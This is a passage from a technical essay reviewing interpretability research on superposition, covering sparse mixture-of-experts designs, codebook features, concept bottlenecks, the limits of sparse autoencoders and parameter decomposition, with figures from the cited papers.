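The total of 512 × 512 experts is therefore somewhat misleading, because all 512 experts that share an input half compute the same hidden activations and differ only in what they write to the residual stream. If an input half responds to two unrelated features, so do all 512 experts that share it.

Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared them with slightly smaller dense models. On eight sets of test questions, the better version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower on average than the dense models, or 0.7 to 1.7 points lower when the prompt included five worked examples. The loss was much larger when they replaced activations in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, which reduced its average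 score from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on which activations they replaced.

The evidence that the experts are monosemantic is weaker. Park and colleagues list the tokens that most strongly activate selected experts and label each expert. The examples for the expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" include HClO and SO₂, but also the "F" in "Formula F2" and the "R" in "R3 and R4", so the expert may respond more generally to letters in short technical labels. Park and colleagues also report that switching off groups of experts removed knowledge of a subject without harming general performance. This suggests that the groups specialise, but an expert in such a group could still represent many features of its subject. In an example from their code release, between 11 and 102 experts are active on each token of "City and County of San Francisco".

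Yang and colleagues kept eight experts and tried to make each one sparser. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router also favours experts in which few neurons would be active. Computing every expert's activations to find out would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of the expert's weights:

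active neurons ≈ D·Φ(μ/s)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and s are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If the mean is one standard deviation below zero, about 325 of an expert's 2,048 neurons (16%) should be active.

They tested readability on models trained to predict chess moves, because the board position provides a known set of features. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

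| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (better version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet are both designed to make neurons or experts easier to interpret, but both did worse than the plain dense model on these measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's shared parts stop its experts from working independently, and they call on the field to re-evaluate claims that such designs are more interpretable.

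The MoE-X results need similar caution. The comparison holds the number of active parameters fixed, so MoE-X and Switch have four times as many neurons as the dense model. Coverage rises with the number of neurons to choose from, and MoE-X's coverage is barely better than Switch's. Its advantage in reconstruction comes mostly from ReLU, since adding the special router to ReLU experts raised the score only from 0.829 to 0.840. MoE-X also started from the weights of a dense model, which may have given it extra training.

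In an earlier experiment from the same paper, widening an ordinary dense layer to 8,192 neurons gave a coverage of 0.53. The experiments may not be directly comparable, but the result suggests that width matters at least as much as routing.

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary text at two sizes, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On one test set, the smaller MoE-X scored 19.4, compared with 18.4 for Switch and 22.8 for the smaller GPT-2. At the larger size, MoE-X scored 14.8 and Switch scored 15.4. The extra sparsity therefore did not consistently worsen perplexity compared with Switch. The improvement over GPT-2 means little because the mixtures have many more parameters.

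The MoE-X paper measured readability by having one language model describe what activates each neuron and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. The smaller MoE-X scored about as well as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2. The larger one scored better, but that comparison is uneven because the autoencoder features came from the smaller GPT-2.

### Replacing activations with codes

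A mixture limits which neurons are active, but any active neuron can still take a whole range of values. Codebooks remove this freedom. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers and inserted a list of learned vectors, called codes, after their attention heads or MLP blocks. The network compares each activation vector a with every code, finds the k codes whose directions are closest to it, and passes on only their sum:

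a → c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

The length of *a* is lost, along with any detail that the chosen codes don't capture. Tamkin and colleagues then trained the whole network further so that it could adapt.

The number of possible choices limits how much information a codebook can pass. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, the limit is log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, whereas a vector of 128 numbers can hold 512 bits even at four bits each. Each code is either on or off, so weak activations can't carry hidden features as they may after SoLU.

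To test the method on known features, Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which can be followed by ten others. They trained a four-layer transformer with a width of 128 on these sequences and measured how often it generated valid transitions. The table also lists the maximum information that k active codes can carry.

| Codebooks | Active codes per codebook | Maximum information | Valid transitions |
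|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 of 10,000 | 13 bits | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 of 2,000 | 39 bits | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 of 20,000 | 184 bits | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 of 20,000 | 1,112 bits | 95.8% |

In the model with one active code, many codes corresponded to single states, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. The codes are therefore readable and important to the computation.

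But this model also lost the most performance. The drop nearly disappears with 128 active codes, as many as the vector has dimensions, but Tamkin and colleagues didn't show that the codes are equally readable at that setting. Using a codebook on the attention heads alone reduced performance very little, with 96.4% valid transitions, but the MLP layers can still use superposition.

With a small k, a codebook may also need a separate code for each combination of features. Suppose a token has one of 100 topics and one of 100 grammatical roles. With k = 1, a codebook needs 10,000 codes to represent every combination, and no code stands for a topic alone. With k = 2, 200 codes are enough, but the directions of the two active codes may overlap. In either case, the residual stream can have superposition, because the codebooks restrict only what each part adds to it.

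Tamkin and colleagues' largest model had 410 million parameters and 24 layers. After further training on Wikipedia articles, its loss was 2.41 without codebooks, 2.74 with eight active codes per attention head, and 2.55 with 64. The loss with eight codes was about the same as the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Codes detected simple text patterns more precisely than the best neurons did, and activating codes for a topic made the model write about that topic. However, the language models they analysed had codebooks only on the attention heads, so these results don't show that the MLP layers were free of superposition.

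### Sparse attention and new operations

Designers can also constrain attention. An ordinary attention head gives some weight to every earlier token, which makes it hard to see which tokens matter. Barez and colleagues describe SPARTAN, a 2025 model by Lei and colleagues that predicts how objects in a scene will behave. Its training penalises the number of attention connections while requiring the model to predict as well as a dense one. Barez and colleagues also report that making attention sparse in a trained language model reduced the number of components through which one feature affects another.

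Sparse attention limits which tokens a head reads from, but not how the head represents the information. A head that reads from one token can still copy a vector with hundreds of overlapping features. Sparse attention may simplify circuits a great deal without removing any superposition.

Other researchers change the basic operation of a layer. Barez and colleagues describe the sparse mixture of linear transforms, which replaces an MLP with a few active matrices chosen from a larger set. An analyst would then look for operations, such as a rotation that implements addition, instead of features. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) similarly approximates a trained MLP layer with a sparse selection of linear maps. To save parameters, the maps share most of their weights:

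y = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ∗ (Dᵀz)

Here z is a dense hidden vector, D is a matrix shared by all the maps, cₙ is a list of scaling factors for map n, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Only the coefficients aₙ are sparse, so features can still overlap in z, and the original model is unchanged.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned curve on each connection in place of a single weight, and each node adds the results. Researchers can plot every curve and sometimes replace it with a simple formula. But a node can still add curves for unrelated features. Barez and colleagues also note that nobody has convincingly shown that these networks work at the size of a large language model.

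### Named concepts and the side channel

A designer can fix the meanings of features in advance instead of interpreting them after training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has a red beak", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) explain that the original 2020 version needs labels for every concept. Newer versions use other AI models to generate the labels.

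This works reasonably well for identifying birds, but nobody can list every concept that a language model needs. A model limited to 1,000 named concepts would lose everything else in the text. A common remedy is to add unlabelled units next to the named ones:

output = W₁c + W₂u

where c contains the named concepts and u is the side channel. Training labels c but does not say what u should represent.

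Unnamed features can also pass through u. If the text requires 10,000 unnamed features and u has 500 dimensions, the pressure toward superposition is the same there as in any other layer. Narrowing u forces out some features but also increases the pressure on the rest to overlap.

The side channel can also carry copies of named concepts. Suppose the score for a French word is 3c₁ + 3u₁, and both c₁ and u₁ are 1 whenever the text is French. Setting the named unit c₁ to zero reduces the score from 6 to 3, but the model still detects French through u₁. To find such copies, one could train a probe to predict each named concept from u. Replacing u with its average would show how much the model depends on the side channel as a whole.

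Removing u doesn't guarantee that only named concepts pass. If c₁ can take any value between 0 and 1, the model could use 0.90 for French text about law and 0.95 for French text about sport. Forcing each concept to be either on or off would prevent this, but it would also discard real differences in degree.

### A vision model with polysemantic features

Norrenbrock and colleagues studied the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), an image classifier that typically assigns five features to each class. Every weight in its final layer is either 0 or 1, so the score for a class is the sum of its assigned features. A model that classifies 200 kinds of bird might have only 50 features, which is enough to give each kind its own combination because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50. The features have no labels, but one can see exactly how each affects the answer.

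Norrenbrock and colleagues state that this design prevents superposition in the final features because the last layer reads each neuron separately. But the neurons are polysemantic. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, each feature helps identify about 100, and it is hard to think of one visual property that 100 classes share equally. Training rewards a feature for being active on any of its classes, so it can respond to one concept in some of them and a different concept in others.

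To separate these meanings, Norrenbrock and colleagues looked at which neurons in earlier layers were active whenever a feature was active. They compressed these patterns to a single number per image, clustered the numbers, and treated each cluster as a concept. They used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. In the resulting model, MonoQPM, they found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature for birds, 2.4 for cars and 4.9 for ImageNet.

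The most convincing test used a mixture of bird and car photographs. Many QPM features were used for both birds and cars, which are unlikely to share any concept except colour. The method was not given the collection each class came from, but in three standard architectures it split all such features cleanly into bird features and car features.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested whether splitting the features is useful. They used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. A polysemantic feature adds to the scores of irrelevant classes, which makes the set larger. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets included the right answer 88% of the time and were 66% as large as QPM's. However, MonoQPM determines which meaning is present by checking which of the feature's classes already has the highest score, so some of the improvement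 may come from reinforcing the model's best guess. Even a simpler method that only grouped similar classes made the sets smaller.

The simple final layer increases the loss. On ImageNet, the loss was 1.35 for QPM and 1.36 for MonoQPM, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The earlier layers are ordinary, so features can still overlap there.

Whether even the final layer is free of superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each neuron is one feature, there can't be more features than dimensions. But if the features are the concepts MonoQPM finds, the ImageNet model has about 250 of them on 50 neurons. That is superposition by Elhage and colleagues' definition, and concepts that share a neuron overlap completely.

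## Whether extracted features and circuits are the network's own

Nobody has shown that any of these designs removes superposition from a whole language model, so researchers still need extraction. If extraction worked well enough, they wouldn't have to remove superposition. Besides being interpretable, the extracted features would have to account for everything the network does and be the units it computes with, not just a convenient summary of its activations.

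### What the reconstruction misses

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that at least some of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error consists of features missing from its dictionary rather than noise.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight autoencoders trained on the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Copying features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one usually reduced the reconstruction error if the smaller dictionary had nothing similar. If it already had a close match, the error usually rose, because the reconstruction then included the same thing twice.

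Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature is active, the smallest dictionary had a squared error of 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other text. The second-smallest dictionary also had a higher error on text where the feature is active, but the gap was half as big.

Making the dictionary 128 times larger lowered the error from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling lowered it by only 0.07. This fits Gao and colleagues' estimate that some error would remain no matter how many features the dictionary had.

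Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, so we can't count how many an autoencoder has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. The most common features were active on about 6% of examples and the rarest on about three in a million. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 units and the right target for the number of active features.

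All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, the fixed-k design used on GPT-4, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These numbers are consistent because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. This is a problem for safety claims, which depend on the rare features too.

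The test may be harder than the real problem. It had only 100 dimensions, and by a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, identifying 20 active features reliably takes about 200, even for someone who knows all 3,200 directions. But the directions could be learned, since the fixed-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them when all features were equally common. A close variant, which lets the number of active features differ between inputs, recovered three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. So recovery depends heavily on the autoencoder's design, and we can't tell from the reconstruction error which design has found the right features.

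### Splitting, composition and absorption

Larger dictionaries also split features that smaller ones found, as happened to the feature for San Francisco. But the pressure towards sparsity can merge features as well, so using ever larger dictionaries may not lead to the smallest meaningful units.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so only one has to be active at a time. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing a blue square with both features takes a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" feature needs only √2, or about 1.41. The usual penalty on total strength therefore favours the combined feature.

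The example also shows how an autoencoder can make a network appear to use superposition when it doesn't. The six original features fit at right angles in six dimensions, but the larger dictionary has nine interpretable features in the same space, too many to all be at right angles.

To see whether real features are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 units and used about four for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the units, a language model picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

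This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues don't know whether a single correct set of units exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. That's sensible for many investigations, but a list of features that depends on dictionary size isn't the complete inventory the safety argument requires.

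Another failure, absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for words that begin with S and another, perpendicular to it, for snakes. On the word "snake" both are present at strength 1, so an autoencoder with a unit for each direction needs a total strength of 2. If the snake unit's direction also includes the initial letter, that unit alone is enough, at a strength of 1.41. The S unit then stays at zero on "snake", even though the model still represents the letter. Someone who looked only at examples where the S unit is active would never see this exception. Similarly, a deception feature could stay at zero on one kind of deception because a more specific feature has absorbed it.

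Barez and colleagues list absorption, splitting, duplicated features, and features that change with the random seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. For the last of these, Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Features can be real even if they differ from one training run to the next. Suppose a model has ten million rare features and each dictionary has room for one million. If each training run picked a million at random, two dictionaries would share only about 10% of their features, although every feature in both was real. Some features are also stable, such as the one for Arabic that Bricken and colleagues found in two separately trained transformers. But instability shows that a single dictionary isn't a complete list, and a feature that appears in only one run needs more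 evidence than one that appears in many.

### Interpretable features from random networks

If an untrained network gives features that look as interpretable as a trained network's, interpretability can't be good evidence that the features come from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether untrained networks do this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained embeddings in some versions.

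A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It was then given text with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

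The random-network control suggests that extracted features can come from the input rather than from anything the network learned. In a random network, a given token still enters as the same vector each time, and some trace of it survives in later layers. Because there are many more tokens than dimensions, the input itself already has something like superposition. A unit that responds to one token is therefore easy to find and describe.

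Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Trained networks therefore seem to have features that random ones lack, and the usual score doesn't measure the difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim more than this. Tests of how a feature affects the output, like those for the Arabic feature, still count as evidence, because a random network has no useful predictions to damage.

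Their toy experiments bear more directly on superposition. They passed random Gaussian vectors, which are not built from sparse features, through an untrained MLP. A few active units could reconstruct the outputs almost as well as when the inputs did have sparse features. A successful sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a network had superposition.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They compared three such baselines with ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In the second, the encoder stayed random and the decoder learned. In the third, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.

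| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the baselines aren't entirely random. Each still trains part of the autoencoder. The constraint on the third is also looser than it sounds, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). At Gemma's width of 2,304, two random directions typically have a similarity of only 0.02, so this baseline can learn quite a lot about the true features. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can score highly without accurate directions, but it doesn't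 show that ordinary autoencoders have learned nothing.

### Comparison with simple probes

Another test of the features is whether they help with a practical task. For detecting a known concept, the natural baseline is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. The autoencoder computes its features from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. With enough examples, a sufficiently flexible probe on the original vector should therefore do at least as well as any detector that uses only the features. The features could still help when labels are scarce, if the dictionary already has a feature for the concept.

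Autoencoders have had disappointing results. Korznikov and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) as evidence that autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) as evidence that autoencoders underperform in applications.

Supporters can reply that autoencoders, unlike probes, can find features nobody thought to look for. This makes them useful for generating hypotheses that researchers can test by other means, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is complete or accurate.

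A poor result in such a comparison isn't strong evidence that the features are false, either. The network may not use the concept that a person labelled, and a probe can find a direction that predicts the label but has no effect on the network's output. A method could be good at detecting concepts but bad at describing the network's computation, or the reverse.

### From features to attribution graphs

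Explaining a computation requires knowing how features produce other features. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations at one point in the network, so it can't show what an MLP layer does to its input. A transcoder can, because it uses a few active features to predict the layer's output from its input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

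If transcoders replace all the MLP layers, most of the connections between features become simple. Say feature i writes to the residual stream in direction dᵢ, and a later feature j reads from it in direction eⱼ. If feature i has strength aᵢ, its direct contribution to the input of feature j is

aᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ)

An attribution graph shows these contributions for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. The analyst removes nodes and edges that have little effect on the answer. Attention also moves features between tokens, and the graph usually treats the attention weights as fixed for that prompt.

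The graph is much easier to follow than the original network, but it describes a substitute for it. The transcoders have their own reconstruction errors, and they can predict an MLP layer's output without computing it in the same way. The graph also applies to only one prompt. The obvious starting point for explaining what the model does on all prompts is the product eⱼ · dᵢ, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

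### Interference weights

Many of these products arise by chance because of superposition. Suppose a model with a width of 4,096 has a million features, and one of them has a useful connection of strength 0.05 to another, or 3.2 times the typical overlap of 1/64. About 1,400 unrelated features would have stronger connections to the first feature by chance, some positive and some negative. Training does little to remove a chance connection if the two features never occur together, or if other contributions always outweigh it.

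Researchers call these interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. The group had studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them. On a single prompt, only the active features matter, so connections from inactive features have no effect.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained model, the connection from "IN" to "utions". The model still completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" correctly with "E". The note divides that prediction into contributions from the current token, from attention and from the MLP. Each contribution gives its highest score to a different token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total. Reading only the strongest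 connections would give a very misleading picture of how the model arrived at its answer.

The note also measures a connection's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. For "utions", the connection from "IN" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle of the range. A large weight isn't always an accident, though. The strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, as they should.

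Helpfulness gives another estimate of how many connections the model needs. In a random sample of connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, though some of those effects were too small to tell apart from chance. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate assumes that the effect of removing many connections equals the sum of the effects of removing each one, which may not be true.

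### Features of the activations or of the model

Better features might need fewer connections, but there may be a reason extraction doesn't find them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post written at Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations on their own tends to find features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistical structure, instead of features of the model, which the model's own computations use.

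In the example with three colours and three shapes, the model has six features if later layers read colour and shape separately. If later layers respond differently to each combination, it may make more sense to say that the model has nine. The activations could be exactly the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the activations cannot determine which description is right.

Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, arguing that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, a model might use "blue" and "square" in some computations and "blue square" in others, which makes all three features of the model. But the activation vector is already the sum of the "blue" and "square" vectors, so adding a "blue square" vector would count the same content twice. A perfect reconstruction of the activations would therefore have to leave out a feature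 that the model uses.

These arguments show that extraction from activations can fail, but not that it must. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* has "may" in its title because its argument isn't conclusive, as one author acknowledged in a discussion of it. Researchers can also test whether the model uses the features they extract, as Bricken and colleagues did, but these tests don't help to find features that the extraction missed.

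### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights because they carry out the computation. It aims to write them as a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any given input. In 2025, Dan Braun and others introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the compute the method needs. According to the October version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), both papers dealt mainly with toy models. Other researchers had applied the stochastic method to parts of a larger model, but not to a whole language model.

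Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces plus a remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction, V_c, and writes to one direction, U_c. A second network estimates how important each piece is on each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then tests these estimates by scaling the pieces:

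W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The remainder also gets a scaling factor, which this formula omits. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay intact, and one with an importance of 0 may be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1. Training minimises the difference between the original network's predictions and the scaled network's. It also penalises high importances, pieces that are important on many tokens, and a large remainder.

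In the pentagon example, the matrix W has two rows and five columns, and we can split it into five components, one for each column. When only A is active and the bias is −0.309, as in the earlier example, we can remove or shrink any combination of the other four components without changing the output at all. Superposition therefore doesn't stop the method from splitting this matrix into five separate mechanisms, even though it has only two rows.

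When A and C are both active, the network outputs a false positive for B. Removing B's component would change the output by eliminating this error, so the component counts as important even though B is absent. That is correct if the goal is to describe what the network does, but the description then includes interference.

According to Braun and colleagues, such methods can recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including ones that work on features in superposition. Toy models aren't always as well understood as they seem, though. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the model with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, which came from the same 2025 paper as the first version of the method, probably doesn't compute in superposition.

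Braun and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, about 205 pieces were important for each token.

| Pieces used (without the remainder) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
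| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into its training the original model had the same loss. Replacing activations at one place in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction gave 10% on a similar measure. Matching that for a whole model is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because this model is tiny compared with GPT-4.

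Braun and colleagues found that the decomposition's pieces gave a lower loss than transcoder features for the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the decomposition depended on the choice of objective less than the transcoders did.

A clearer advantage is that the pieces didn't split. The number of pieces in use stayed roughly constant when between half and four times as many were allowed, whereas larger transcoders kept using more features. The pieces can also span several attention heads, which most other methods treat as separate units.

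### Why the ablations are random or adversarial

The method would be much weaker if it only removed all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose 1,000 pieces affect a word's score, half raising it by 0.01 each and half lowering it by 0.01 each. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged, so they seem unimportant. Scaling each by a random number between 0 and 1 changes the score by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 that raise the score lowers it by 5, which could easily change the prediction.

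The same test discourages splitting one piece into near-copies. Suppose training produced ten, each able to do the whole job, and marked only one as important on any input. That one alone would give the right output, but adding the other nine, each scaled at random, would make the total about 5.5 times as large as it should be.

With about 9,800 unimportant pieces on a token, there are more than 2⁹⁷⁰⁰ ways to remove some and keep others, which is too many to check. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore tested random scales. Random tests can miss a harmful combination because most of the small effects cancel out. Braun and colleagues also search for the most harmful scales by repeatedly adjusting them to make the predictions worse.

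Their decomposition fails under a long search. They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones.

It isn't clear how much robustness to demand. Someone who can adjust thousands of pieces may assemble computations the network never performs, much as pruning assembled a circuit for the nonsense pronoun rule. Braun and colleagues also think complete robustness might be undesirable. But without an agreed standard, whether a decomposition passes can depend on how long the search runs.

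### A circuit with six pieces or 150

The circuits researchers find depend heavily on the test they use. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Braun and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction, first without random or adversarial tests and then with both.

Without the tests, the search produced a neat circuit of six pieces. Some carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the others detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. But the probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary can scale the other pieces.

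With the tests, the circuit has 150 pieces. Its strongest paths are nearly the same as in the small circuit, so the simple explanation was partly right. The other pieces seem to matter because they suppress competing predictions. This circuit is still incomplete, since adversarial scaling lowers the probability to 0.443. Braun and colleagues don't try to explain all of it, and not all of its pieces are easy to interpret. One on the gender path responds to female names but also to various scientific contexts.

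The small circuit's probability of 0.895 is itself a warning sign, because the full model's probability is much lower and an explanation should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answer. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers prune a large network without adversarial tests, which would include much of the work on circuits.

Even fully faithful extraction may show that a dense network uses hundreds of parts to choose one pronoun, which weakens the case for leaving superposition in place. OpenAI's weight-sparse model uses a 12-node circuit to close a string. The tasks and units are too different for a direct comparison, and OpenAI's pruning didn't use adversarial tests, so that circuit might also grow under a stricter standard. Still, changing how a network is trained might make its circuits simpler, which extraction can't do because it only describes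 the circuits already there.
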